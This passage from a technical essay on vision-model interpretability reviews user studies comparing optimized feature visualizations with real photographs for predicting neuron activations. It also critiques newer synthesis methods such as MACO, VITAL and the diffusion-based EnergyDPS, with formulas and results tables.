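The optimized images in publications may be unusually clear ones, so Borowski and colleagues compared randomly chosen channels with hand-picked ones, most of them from the examples that accompany *Feature Visualization*. Participants were slightly more accurate on the hand-picked channels, but the difference was not significant, and photographs still helped them more than optimized images did. The experiment had so few participants that it could easily have missed a small effect of hand-picking.

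Geirhos and colleagues suggest that photographs may help more than optimized images because the network processes optimized images along different paths. But their layer-by-layer test covered output units, while Borowski and colleagues tested channels inside the network. Geirhos and colleagues also see no conflict between their theorem and people's success at the task, because a person's guesses may happen to suit the neurons in a real network.

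### Covering part of a photograph

Optimized images are supposed to separate the causes of an activation from things that merely accompany them. If they do, people who have seen them should be good at predicting how the neuron's activation changes when part of an image is removed. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this on Inception-V1 in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021).

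The researchers took a photograph that strongly activates a channel and made two copies. In each copy they covered a different 90-pixel-wide square with its average colour. One square was placed where it lowers the activation most, and the other where it leaves the activation highest. Participants saw nine reference images and picked the copy they thought activated the channel more. If the channel responds to a dog's eye, for example, the right choice is the copy in which the eye is visible.

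The experiment included 323 crowdworkers, and the main comparison used 50 people for each type of reference. The two lead researchers also did the task to estimate how well a careful, informed person could do.

| References | Crowdworkers | Two researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized images | 67% | 69% |
| Real photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Five photographs and four optimized images | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for one important patch | 66% | 70% |
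| None | 60% | 62% |

All four types of reference helped crowdworkers by 6 or 7 points, with no significant difference between them. The result for the mixed set is especially disappointing, because researchers often look at both kinds of picture together and expect each to make up for the other's weaknesses.

People without references were right 60% of the time because the photograph itself contains clues. Zimmermann and colleagues worked out how well some simple rules would do:

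| Rule for choosing a copy | Correct |
|---|---|
| The square is further from the centre | 49% |
| The square hides less of the main object | 63% |
| The square hides an area with less contrast | 63% |
| The square hides an area that people are less likely to look at | 61% |

A person who knows nothing about the channel but always keeps the main object visible would therefore be only 4 points less accurate than a crowdworker shown nine optimized images.

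The study doesn't prove that optimized and real images are equally useful. The margins of error are about 4 points for optimized images and 3 for photographs, so a true difference of up to about 5 points in either direction would fit the data. A square of fixed size is also crude, because it can hide a dog's whole face when only the eye matters. In that case, even someone who understands the channel perfectly gains little from knowing about the eye.

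The researchers also measured how often participants agreed with each other, using Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of trials in which two people gave the same answer, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa was 0.33 between people who saw photographs, 0.28 between people who saw no references, and 0.14 between people who saw optimized images. If chance agreement is 50%, two people gave the same answer in about 67%, 64% and 57% of trials, respectively. People therefore seem to have interpreted the optimized images quite differently from one another. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that familiarity helps people use the same information in photographs. This explanation is a little like the in-distribution argument, but it concerns people instead of CLIP.

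### More networks and harder choices

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) used the first task again on nine networks, ranging from Inception-V1 to ConvNeXt and including a ResNet and a vision transformer trained with CLIP's method. More than 1,900 people took part, and about 30 of them judged each of the 767 units.

With real images as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. They were less accurate with optimized images for all seven networks that had them. The paper calls the scores for optimized images "already fairly low" in the easiest version of the task. It has no optimized images for the two vision transformers because the usual method didn't produce coherent pictures for them.

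The gap was smaller for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples. Optimized images helped people significantly more with this network than with an ordinary ResNet-50, which fits the idea that adversarial patterns are part of what makes such images hard to interpret. Photographs that activate its units were still far more helpful.

For each unit, the researchers looked for the most varied set of optimized images that still activated it at least as strongly as the best photographs did. The resulting images activated the units more strongly than the photographs but were worse explanations, so weak optimization can't account for the photographs' advantage. People's confidence was also a better guide to their accuracy with photographs. For almost all of the networks, people who saw photographs were more often right when they felt confident, while the same was true of optimized images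 for two networks at most.

People were much less accurate with both kinds of picture when the choice became harder. In the easy version, the two photographs in the middle of the screen come from the very ends of the activation range. A harder version, run on ResNet-50 and its CLIP-trained counterpart, used photographs from the 99th percentile, paired with equally moderate ones from the other end. A photograph at the 99th percentile is still a strong example, since only about 12,800 of the 1.28 million ImageNet training images activate the unit more. Accuracy with real references dropped sharply, and accuracy with optimized images fell close to chance.

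The researchers consider the harder version fair because the activations tail off smoothly, with no separate peak for the strongest images. But a smooth tail doesn't guarantee that the strongest images and slightly weaker ones show the same thing. With the neuron for snow and dog-like animals, for instance, even someone who understood the references perfectly would have no way to tell that the dogs activate it.

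### Do real references give the answer away?

The main objection to the forced-choice task is that real references resemble the right answer, since both are photographs from the top of the same ranking. According to the appendix of *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, the 2023 study took its references from a unit's top 180 images and its strongly activating test photographs from the next 20. A participant might match one picture of a bird with nine others without working out that the unit responds to feathers.

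About 95% of the photographs that activate the hypothetical neuron for railway tracks also show a train. Suppose Ann sees the real references and wrongly concludes that the neuron detects trains. She still picks the right photograph in about 97.5% of trials. In 95% of trials, the strongly activating photograph shows a train, so she picks it. In the rest, neither photograph shows one, so she guesses and is right half the time.

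Ben sees optimized images of bare tracks. In 80% of trials he recognizes the tracks and answers correctly, and in the other 20% he can't make out the image and guesses, so he is right 90% of the time. Accuracy is 7.5 points higher with the photographs, although only Ben ever had the correct explanation.

A different pair of photographs would reverse the result. If the choice is between empty tracks and a train at a platform with its tracks out of sight, Ann is wrong every time and Ben is still right in 90% of trials. The pairs in the published studies weren't chosen to separate causes from coincidences in this way.

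Borowski and colleagues anticipated the objection and reply that explanations of a network are mainly meant to show how its units behave on natural inputs, so natural inputs are the right test. They add that supporters of optimized images say these images show more precisely what a unit responds to because they aren't limited to real photographs. If that precision helped people understand how units respond to photographs, it should have made their predictions more accurate.

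This is a good reply for anyone who wants to predict a network's behaviour on ordinary photographs. Ann's explanation is wrong, but it predicts well as long as trains and tracks keep appearing together. Her correct predictions don't show that she understands the neuron, and the covered-square task suggests that this distinction matters. Both options in that task come from the same photograph, so people can't find the answer by matching whole scenes, and real references had no advantage among crowdworkers. Part of their lead in the first task may therefore come from simple resemblance. But the covered squares were hard to judge with any kind of picture, and that difficulty may have hidden a real difference.

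Another problem with the task is that people can find the answer by elimination. If the least activating references all show corn and so does one of the test photographs, the other must be right, whatever the unit detects. Colin and Goetschalckx measured this effect by replacing the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which give little information about the unit. If elimination didn't help, people would have been right half the time. They were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 (62 people) and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32 (46 people).

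The new baselines change how the two networks compare. In the 2023 study, people scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on ViT-B/32, but the ResNet-50 score is 23 points above its new baseline and the ViT-B/32 score is about 26 points above. Elimination doesn't explain the whole advantage of photographs, because people also predicted better with them when Borowski and colleagues showed only one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, which made elimination impossible. It could still explain some of the larger gap with 18 reference images, if people can recognize what the least activating images show more easily in photographs than in optimized images.

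### Purposes the results don't cover

In all three studies, people predicted responses only to photographs. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well either kind of picture helps people predict responses to unusual input, such as the images with planted triggers in the study by Casper and colleagues.

The test photographs and the real reference photographs both came from ImageNet. If a neuron responds most to something that ImageNet lacks, a person who has seen only the top ImageNet photographs can do well in the task without learning about that feature. Showing the feature clearly in an optimized image would not improve anyone's score, because no test photograph contains it. The results are also irrelevant to someone who has a network but no suitable photographs to run through it.

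Researchers also usually work more slowly than the participants did. They can look at a picture for an hour, form a hypothesis and test it on new images. An optimized image that confuses a crowdworker who looks at it for seven seconds might still give a researcher the idea of testing the neuron on empty tracks. When the covered-square task gave participants both kinds of picture, it tested only what they could learn from a quick look.

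All three studies used optimized images in the style of *Feature Visualization*, a method from 2017. Later methods aim for more natural pictures, and the paper on VITAL includes a user study. The poor results may reflect the 2017 method more than optimization in general. They still influenced *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, which used real images in its automated version of the task because people had consistently done worse with optimized ones.

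### People and newer networks

Work from 2025 and 2026 has moved on to vision transformers and sparse autoencoder features, but most of it does not test whether optimized images help people more than photographs do. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeated the covered-square task with output units from three networks. It compared two kinds of optimized images, made with the *Feature Visualization* method and with MACO, with each other and with no pictures, but not with photographs.

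*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) had 16 students look at pictures of sparse autoencoder features and of ordinary neurons, and answer "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether each was interpretable. These ratings are quick to collect, but a person can find a picture clear and still misunderstand it.

Colin and Goetschalckx found signs of this in their 2026 study of six vision transformers, which used other tasks instead of the forced choice. In one task, participants saw pictures of a sparse autoencoder feature, then clicked where they thought it would be active in a new photograph. The score compares the click with a map of where the feature is active, with 50 corresponding to an area of average activation and 100 to the peak. In another task, participants described the feature in words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

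| Network | Median click score | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained on labelled images | 86 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S, a smaller version | 80.3 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 3.68 |

People were most confident about DINOv2's features and worst at locating them. The best predictor of a network's score was how concentrated its features' activity was within an image. People can tell what to look for when a feature is active on one small part of an image, but when it is active across half the scene, they have to guess what the parts of that area have in common.

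Every participant saw a MACO image, nine photographs, and nine maps of where the feature was active in those photographs. The study therefore shows that people can learn a good deal from the whole set, but not which part they learned from.

Automated tests don't yet show which pictures help people predict a neuron. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted a prediction test from language models. A language model proposes an explanation of a feature from captions of image patches and the feature's activation on each patch. A language model then uses the explanation to predict activations on other images, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual values. The team checked this score in a user study and found that established measures of interpretability correlated neither with it nor with each other. Because their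 test turns every image into captions, it can't measure how much the pictures themselves help a person.

The clicking task could answer that question with few changes. One group would see only the optimized image, another only the photographs, and a third both. The activity maps would be left out because only the photographs have them. Participants couldn't succeed by ruling out a wrong photograph, and they would have to find the feature within a scene, which is harder than recognizing a similar scene. Adding photographs that separate things that usually appear together, such as empty tracks, would also show whether people had learned what activates the neuron or only what tends to appear with it.

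## Methods that keep synthesized images close to real ones

People predicted neurons' responses better from photographs than from images made with the 2017 recipe, but photographs can't show a feature that the dataset lacks. Several newer methods try to avoid both problems by using information from real images to synthesize new ones. MACO uses one set of averages from a photo collection, VITAL uses the activations of about 50 real images, and generator methods use a model trained on a whole dataset. Using more information from real images tends to make the synthesized ones more realistic, but also makes it harder to tell which parts of them come from the neuron.

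### MACO: natural magnitudes, adjustable phases

Each wave in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. The older Fourier method adjusts both. When Fel and colleagues averaged the wave strengths of images it had produced for a vision transformer, they found far more energy in fine waves than ImageNet photographs have. MACO prevents this by fixing every magnitude at its average for natural images, $r$, and optimizing only the phases $\varphi$:

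$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi} \; \mathbb{E}_T\Big[a\big(T(F^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big]$$

Here $F^{-1}$ turns the waves back into an image, and $T$ is a random transformation. MACO needs only two kinds, added noise and random crops.

Fel and colleagues fix the magnitudes because experiments on human vision suggest that people recognize objects mainly by phase. For instance, the pixel rows (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5), with brightness measured from mid-grey, contain the same waves at the same magnitudes and differ only in phase, which makes the first a dot and the second a bar.

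The magnitude constraint rules out little. MACO starts from random phases, so its first image shows only cloudy noise even though its magnitudes are already natural.

Fel and colleagues used the studied network's own layers to measure how far each synthesized image lay from the nearest photograph of its class. MACO's distances were 19% to 40% shorter than the Fourier method's across three networks. MACO improved a second measure, which compares whole sets of images using a separate network, by only 2% to 8%. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but the second is closer to what a judge encoder does.

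MACO's prior is too weak to produce a dog's eye by itself, so a recognizable eye in a MACO image probably comes from the studied network. The constraint can still distort the image. If a neuron responds to evenly spaced stripes, its ideal image has nearly all its energy in a few waves, but MACO has to include all the other waves at their usual strength. Researchers could check for such distortion by repeating the optimization with magnitudes from a different photo collection and seeing which parts of the image remain.

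### VITAL: matching activations to real images

VITAL doesn't maximize the neuron's activation directly. Görgün and colleagues instead adjust the image until its activations in several layers are distributed like those of real reference images. For each channel, they sort the activations from lowest to highest and compare them rank by rank:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(z_{(i)} - \bar r_{(i)}\big)^2$$

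where $z_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th lowest activation for the synthesized image and $\bar r_{(i)}$ is the average of the $i$-th lowest activations across the reference images. The full objective combines this loss over several layers and adds small penalties for large pixel values and total variation.

For example, a channel with four positions might have activations of (0, 5, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 0, 1) for two real reference images. Sorting each list and then averaging them position by position gives (0, 0, 1, 4). If the synthesized image gives (9, 0, 8, 7), the loss pushes the 9 towards 4, the 8 towards 1 and the 7 towards 0. The real images activate this channel strongly at only one position, so VITAL discourages an image that repeats the same pattern everywhere.

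Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that the pictures sometimes lack spatial coherence. For example, an animal can have the right parts in the wrong places. This may be because the loss ignores where in the grid each activation occurs.

VITAL's references for a class are 50 random photographs of that class. For a neuron inside the network, they are the 50 patches that activate it most, each from a different photograph. These patches may share a background that has nothing to do with the neuron, so VITAL multiplies each activation by its relevance to the neuron, calculated with layer-wise relevance propagation. It can also divide a neuron's patches into groups and make a separate image for each group. For channel 485 of a ResNet-50, this produced images of a burrito and a dog's body.

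A more natural synthesized image can activate a neuron at least as strongly as a less natural one. Görgün and colleagues compared synthesized images for 90 neurons inside a ResNet-50 with the 50 photographs that activated each neuron most. An AUC of 0.5 means the two activated the neuron about equally. VITAL scored 0.56. The Fourier method and MACO, which both maximize activation, scored 0.31 and 0.26, so their images usually activated the neurons less than the photographs did.

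### What VITAL's user studies compared

The main study had 58 participants and three tasks. In the first, participants rated from 1 to 5 how well pictures matched the names of ten classes. In the second, they rated how well pictures for ten inner neurons matched real patches that activated those neurons. Görgün and colleagues report roughly ten times as many ratings of 4 or 5 for VITAL as for the other methods in both of these tasks.

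In the third task, participants described nine pictures in their own words, without hints, and a text encoder measured how close each description was to the correct class name. VITAL's median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than those of MACO and DeepInversion. At the 5th percentile, VITAL's similarity was about 0.5, compared with 0.25 for the others.

A second study, with 42 people, used the covered-square task and also asked participants to rate their confidence, up to a maximum of 3.

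| Pictures | Classes, correct | Confidence | Inner neurons, correct | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 2.81 | 95.24% | 2.43 |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 2.62 | – | – |
| MACO | 92.86% | 2.51 | 88.89% | 2.14 |
| Fourier | 90.48% | 2.45 | 87.30% | 2.05 |

The percentages are consistent with 42 answers per method for classes and 126 for inner neurons. VITAL's lead over MACO would then be 3 answers for classes and 8 for inner neurons, which is too small to be sure of. All the methods scored far above the 67% that Zimmermann and colleagues found with optimized images, so the questions were probably easier.

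The free descriptions are the best evidence that people find VITAL's pictures clearer, at least for whole classes. The ratings for inner neurons are weaker evidence, because participants judged how closely each picture resembled the neuron's top patches, and VITAL uses such patches as its target. Neither study compared VITAL with real photographs, so its pictures could be clearer than MACO's and still be no better than showing people the 50 patches VITAL started from.

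The references can also supply content that the neuron doesn't need. If nearly all the top patches for a railway-track neuron include train wheels, VITAL will tend to draw wheels unless the relevance calculation gives them little weight. Görgün and colleagues tested how much the references matter by adding up to 20 photographs from outside the class to them. As more were added, CLIP recognized the resulting images less often, but the ResNet-50 still assigned at least 99.8% of them to the intended class. A high score from the studied network therefore doesn't guarantee that the references were good.

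### Searching among a generator's images

An image generator turns a code $c$ into a picture $G(c)$. A researcher can optimize the code instead of the pixels:

$$c^* = \arg\max_c \; a(G(c))$$

Nguyen and colleagues used a learned generator in 2016. Fel and colleagues avoid learned generators, as do Görgün and colleagues, because it is hard to tell which parts of an image come from the generator and which from the neuron. Fel and colleagues also left these generators out of their benchmark, since a generator trained on natural images will inevitably score well on measures of realism.

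A diffusion model generates an image by starting with random noise and removing the noise in many steps. Two 2025 methods, DiffExplainer and DEXTER, search for a text prompt that makes such a model generate images that strongly activate the target on average. DiffExplainer optimizes vectors that replace words in the prompt, while DEXTER chooses actual words.

In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), Guancheng Zhou and colleagues tested both on features from a DINOv3 model. On one feature, DEXTER's best image reached an activation of 1.4, while the other methods reached about 15. They argue that prompts work for classes, which have names, but can't express many of the features inside a network. That is plausible for features such as a particular curve or mesh texture. However, they were testing competitors to their own method and found DEXTER unstable in their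 setting, so its developers might have got better results.

### Retrieval as a hard cut-off

Zhou and colleagues treat an explanation as a collection of images rather than a single picture. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of image $x$ among natural images and $s(x)$ its activation. Choosing the top images amounts to discarding everything at or below some activation $m$ and keeping the rest in their natural proportions:

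$$q_{\text{hard}}(x) = \begin{cases} p(x)/P(s>m) & \text{if } s(x) > m \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In a top-$k$ search, the number of images determines the cut-off. The alternative keeps every image but gives more weight to those with higher activations:

$$q_\beta(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_x p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}$$

A larger $\beta$ favours high activations more strongly. Here is a made-up case with three images and $e^\beta = 3$, so each extra unit of activation triples an image's weight:

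| Image | Natural probability | Activation | Hard cut-off at 0 | $p \times 3^s$ | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Overgrown tracks | 0.25 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| Clear tracks | 0.25 | 2 | 0.50 | 2.25 | 0.64 |

Dividing the fifth column by its total, 3.5, gives the last column. Both methods raise the average activation from 0.75 among natural images to 1.5. The hard cut-off shows the two track images equally often, while reweighting shows the clear tracks most often and still shows the street occasionally.

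The exponential form follows from a specific goal. Zhou and colleagues look for the collection $q$ that stays as close as possible to natural images while reaching a required average activation. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\text{KL}(q\|p) = \sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

For any $q$, substituting the formula for $q_\beta$ gives

$$\text{KL}(q\|p) = \text{KL}(q\|q_\beta) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_q[s] - \log Z$$

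The last term is the same for every $q$, and the middle term can't fall below $\beta$ times the required activation. The first term is never negative and is zero only when $q = q_\beta$. The reweighted collection is therefore the closest one, if $\beta$ is set so that its average activation just meets the requirement.

### Three biases, and how serious they are

The first is boundary bias. High activations are usually rare, so many of the images above a cut-off are only just above it. If $f$ is the density of activations, the share of the kept images that lie within a small distance $\delta$ of the cut-off is approximately

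$$\delta \, \frac{f(m)}{\int_m^\infty f(u)\,du}$$

Reweighting multiplies $f(u)$ by $e^{\beta u}$, which raises the integral by a larger factor than the value at $m$, so the share of images near the cut-off falls. For example, if activations tail off as $e^{-u}$, 9.5% of the images above the cut-off are within 0.1 of it. Reweighting with $\beta = 0.5$ reduces this to 4.9%.

I doubt this matters much for a short list of top images. Zhou and colleagues show the top four from ImageNet, and even the fourth activates the feature more than almost every other photograph does.

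The second bias is instability. In the three-image case, moving the cut-off from 0.9 to 1.1 removes the overgrown tracks, and the KL divergence from the old collection to the new one is infinite, while raising $e^\beta$ from 3 to 3.3 only moves the share of clear tracks from 64% to 67%. But removing any image makes the divergence infinite, even if it was one of a million and nobody would notice its absence.

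Zhou and colleagues also use total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability), which is more useful here. If activations follow a standard normal distribution and the cut-off is at or above the mean, a small increase in the required average activation changes the hard collection at least three times as much as the reweighted one. The gap widens as the cut-off rises.

They call the third bias an interpretability gap. At the same average activation, the hard cut-off is never closer to natural images than reweighting is. In the three-image case, its KL divergence is 0.69, compared with 0.40 for reweighting. This follows almost directly from the fact that reweighting chooses the closest collection. The result is relevant to what people understand only if closeness to natural images is a good measure of understanding, and the street scene brings the collection closer without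 helping anyone understand the neuron.

As the paper acknowledges, reweighting a finite dataset puts nearly all the weight on the few strongest images as $\beta$ grows. With $e^\beta = 100$, clear tracks would make up 99% of the collection above, so the method would behave much like a top-1 search.

A moderate $\beta$ could still be useful for choosing reference samples. Drawing real photographs from the dataset with these weights would need no generator and would give mostly strong examples, along with some from the middle of the activation range. Zhou and colleagues didn't test this method on DINOv3.

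### Sampling with a diffusion model

To get images that aren't in the dataset, Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. Their method, EnergyDPS, changes how the model removes noise. At each step:

1. The model estimates what the finished image will look like.
2. The studied network calculates the feature's activation on that estimate, and how changing the current noisy image would raise it.
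3. The model removes some noise as usual, and the method moves the image slightly in the direction that raises the activation.

EnergyDPS switches off the last adjustment whenever the activation exceeds a set limit. It uses this approximation because sampling exactly from $q_\beta$ would require a correction that nobody knows how to calculate efficiently. The proofs about reweighting therefore don't fully apply to the images it produces.

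Zhou and colleagues compared three methods on 100 features from a convolutional DINOv3 model, after tuning each method so that its images activated the features about as strongly as the top four photographs did. QualiCLIP and NRQM are automatic measures of picture quality. The last three rows show ratings, from 1 to 4, of how clearly four pictures share a concept.

| | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
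|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 16.51 | 15.34 | 16.20 |
| QualiCLIP | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| NRQM | 4.49 | 6.75 | 6.78 |
| Four people, average | 2.02 | 1.79 | 2.88 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Gemini-3-flash-lite | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |

The averages for people come from the individual scores in the paper's appendix. The main text gives 1.92, 1.95 and 2.92, which seem to leave out the fourth person. All four people preferred EnergyDPS to MACO, but one person, whose average scores for the two methods were 3.57 and 1.02, accounts for most of the gap. For the other three, the averages differed by 0.13 to 0.42.

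The study suggests that EnergyDPS produces clearer pictures than two other synthesis methods. It does not show whether EnergyDPS improves on retrieval, the method criticized in the theory, because nobody rated the top four photographs.

For one feature, the images showed green surfaces and lines like those of a tennis court at lower activations, and consistently showed a tennis ball at higher ones. A viewer who saw only the images for the strongest activations might miss the court. However, the generator has presumably learned that balls and courts go together, so it could have supplied either one. Looking at photographs from different parts of the activation range would help settle whether it did.

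### Separating the neuron from the prior

The main objection to EnergyDPS, as to older generators, is that the realism of its images may reflect the diffusion model's training rather than what the feature detects. Two of Zhou and colleagues' own experiments show that this is a real risk.

In the first, they replaced the ImageNet generator with one trained only on faces. QualiCLIP fell from 0.58 to 0.48, still above MACO's 0.42, and NRQM barely changed. They conclude that a narrow prior makes explanations worse. But if a generator trained only on faces can score this well on 100 varied features, the two scores can't be good measures of whether the pictures explain the features.

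In the second, they guided the images towards both a feature and a text description of a great white shark. Across four images, the CLIP score for how well the image matched the description rose from 4.2 to 40.8 and the content changed markedly, but the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. A generator's biases could likewise change what an image shows without changing the activation much, and nobody might notice.

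The most direct way to check whether an object came from the prior is to edit the image. If an image for the track neuron shows a train, a researcher can replace the train with plausible background and measure the activation again. If the activation barely changes, the train probably came from the prior. This works for any of the methods, though the replacement has to look natural so that the edit itself doesn't affect the neuron.

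Another check is to visualize the same neuron with a different prior. A feature that appears with two generators trained on different photographs is more likely to come from the neuron. For VITAL, the equivalent is to use new reference images. Two generators can share a bias, such as drawing trains on tracks, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than a successful edit.

A reader who can't run the network can compare the published pictures for many unrelated neurons. If the same painterly texture or background style appears in all of them, it probably comes from the method. It also helps if the paper shows what the generator produces without guidance from any neuron.

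### In-distribution for CLIP and DINO?

MACO matches real images only in the average strength of each spatial frequency, so its images can still look unlike anything in CLIP's or DINO's training data. VITAL's images come closer to real ones, but VITAL matches activations in the studied network, and an image can produce normal activations in a ResNet-50 and abnormal ones in CLIP. CLIP's high accuracy on VITAL's class images is encouraging, but it doesn't show that CLIP can compare visualizations of internal neurons.

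Both methods can display images with unimportant areas made transparent, which helps people see what the optimization concentrated on. A judge encoder should get the full image instead, because it would receive the transparent areas as blank regions, much like the masks that Dreyer and colleagues avoided.

Images from a diffusion model trained on ImageNet are the most likely to be in-distribution, especially for the DINO models, which also trained on ImageNet. But guidance moves the images away from the diffusion model's usual output. For one feature, Zhou and colleagues measured this shift with KID, a distance between sets of images. It was 0.32 between two unguided sets and 64.66 between an unguided set and one guided to an activation of about 16. Some of that increase is expected because images of one feature vary less than unguided images. Comparing the guided set with the photographs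 that activate the feature most would show how much of the increase comes from unnatural images.

CLIP would be a safer judge for these images than DINOv3, because EnergyDPS used DINOv3's own gradients to make them.

VITAL's synthesized images may be unnecessary when the judge is an encoder such as CLIP, because the method already requires real patches that activate the neuron, and a researcher could give those to CLIP directly. If VITAL first sorts the patches into groups and makes one image per group, CLIP's comparison of those images will partly reflect the sorting.

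Even a generator whose images are all in-distribution could distort a similarity score. A generator trained only on faces might put a face in every picture for a neuron that responds to dogs and mazes. CLIP could correctly score those pictures as similar, and the neuron would wrongly appear monosemantic.
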